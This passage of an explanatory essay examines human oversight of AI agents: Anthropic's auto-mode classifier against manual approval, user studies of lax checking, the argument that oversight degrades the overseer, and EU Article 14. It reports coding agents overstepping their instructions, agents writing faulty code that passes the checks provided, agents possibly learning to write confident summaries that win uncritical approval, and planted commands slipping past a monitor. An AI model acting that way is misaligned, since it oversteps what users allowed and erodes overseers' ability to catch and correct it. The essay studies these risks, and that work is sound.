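Users chose which mode to use, so this doesn't show that the classifier caused the difference. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, the riskiest work will be in manual mode, and more will go wrong there even if manual review is the better safeguard.

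The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 30 of which involve serious unrequested harm, and all 30 are flagged. If the safety systems flag 476 manual sessions and 1,250 automatic ones in total, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

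People in manual mode also don't necessarily read each command, because they can allow commands in advance with a broad rule. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the harm came from commands allowed this way. Auto mode sets such rules aside, so the classifier may have reviewed commands that no one in manual mode saw. In that case, the comparison would be evidence against broad rules, but only weak evidence about how well people judge the prompts they do see.

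Anthropic could get a better estimate by randomly assigning the default mode to new users and doing an intention-to-treat analysis.

Still, the comparison supports the same conclusion as the planted-command experiment, and auto mode is probably safer than review by the average user. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts this but points out that the classifier let through 11% of the planted commands. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission. A hasty approval can therefore lead the classifier to allow a dangerous action later.

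### When checking less is reasonable

Some users check less on purpose. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they adjusted their checking based on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". Another knew they were checking too little and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. But a third said that when very busy, they might not even notice.

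A rough calculation shows why checking everything can be a bad use of time. Suppose it takes 30 seconds to read a prompt properly, doing so catches 80% of bad commands, and one command in 1,000 is bad. Reading 1,000 prompts takes 500 minutes and catches 0.8 bad commands on average, so the developer spends more than ten hours for each one she stops. That is a poor use of time on a personal project with backups, but it could be an excellent one on a hospital's live database. If she can safely rule out 90% of commands at a glance, she spends just over an hour for each bad command she stops, plus the time spent glancing.

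This defence of checking less depends on people knowing when to look more closely. In a second study, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote faulty code that passed the checks provided. Participants could keep testing until they were satisfied, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 faults for which there was a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they handed over faulty code, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

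In 65 of the 71 cases, people did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but they often chose checks that could not reveal the fault. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the supplied example again could not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero. In five cases, people ran a test that exposed the fault and still didn't recognise it.

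Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so the difference doesn't show that spending longer helped them find the fault.

Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic about people's ability to choose when to check. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because an agent produces more than its user can read and gives her less practice at the work she must understand to judge it. The danger grows if developers train agents on her approvals, because the agents may learn to write confident summaries that she accepts without much thought. Wen and colleagues' experiments with RLHF make that worry credible.

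Mitchell and colleagues also reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They say a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to follow a plan as it unfolds. This difference explains why supervising agents is hard, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it. Their evidence for that decline comes largely from self-reports and studies of other uses of AI.

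Dissanayake and colleagues' results give each side some support. People who said they used agents often were no better or worse at fixing faults than other participants, though a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate difference. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners fixed 17%, so programming skill does seem to matter. If relying on agents makes people worse programmers, it will probably also make them worse supervisors. One interviewee already described their coding skills as "getting rusty". Researchers would need to follow the same developers over a long period to settle the matter.

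People may also become less attentive within minutes when an agent works reliably. When a hidden fault came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so this evidence is weak.

### What European law asks of human overseers

As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, companies that build high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

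1. understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the system's output correctly;
4. disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
5. stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The second confirmation adds very little if both people accept matches simply because the software is usually right.

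Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

An ordinary coding agent falls outside Article 14 because it isn't a high-risk system. For agents in general, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends asking for human decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky and reversible an action is. It also cites a warning from Google DeepMind that attackers may wear reviewers down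 with prompts.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal implications of trying to remove this bias from human oversight. Awareness alone may not help much. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants in advance that the checks covered only basic functions, but the participants still let most of the hidden faults through.

A record of clicks also would not show that oversight was effective. Suppose the hospital's log shows that doctors approved 97% of the chest-pain software's recommendations and overrode 3%. The log proves that they could override the software, but not that they formed their own view of each patient. If the software is wrong about 20% of patients, as in the earlier example, the doctors caught at most 3/20, or 15%, of its mistakes. The approval rate reveals poor oversight here only because the hospital knows how often the software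 is wrong.

Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital could meet both requirements and still have doctors who approve recommendations out of habit. To check whether this is happening, it could add old cases with known outcomes to the doctors' training sessions, include some wrong recommendations, and count how many of the wrong ones the doctors override. The sessions would have to be as busy and repetitive as a normal shift, or the doctors would probably do better in the test than at work.
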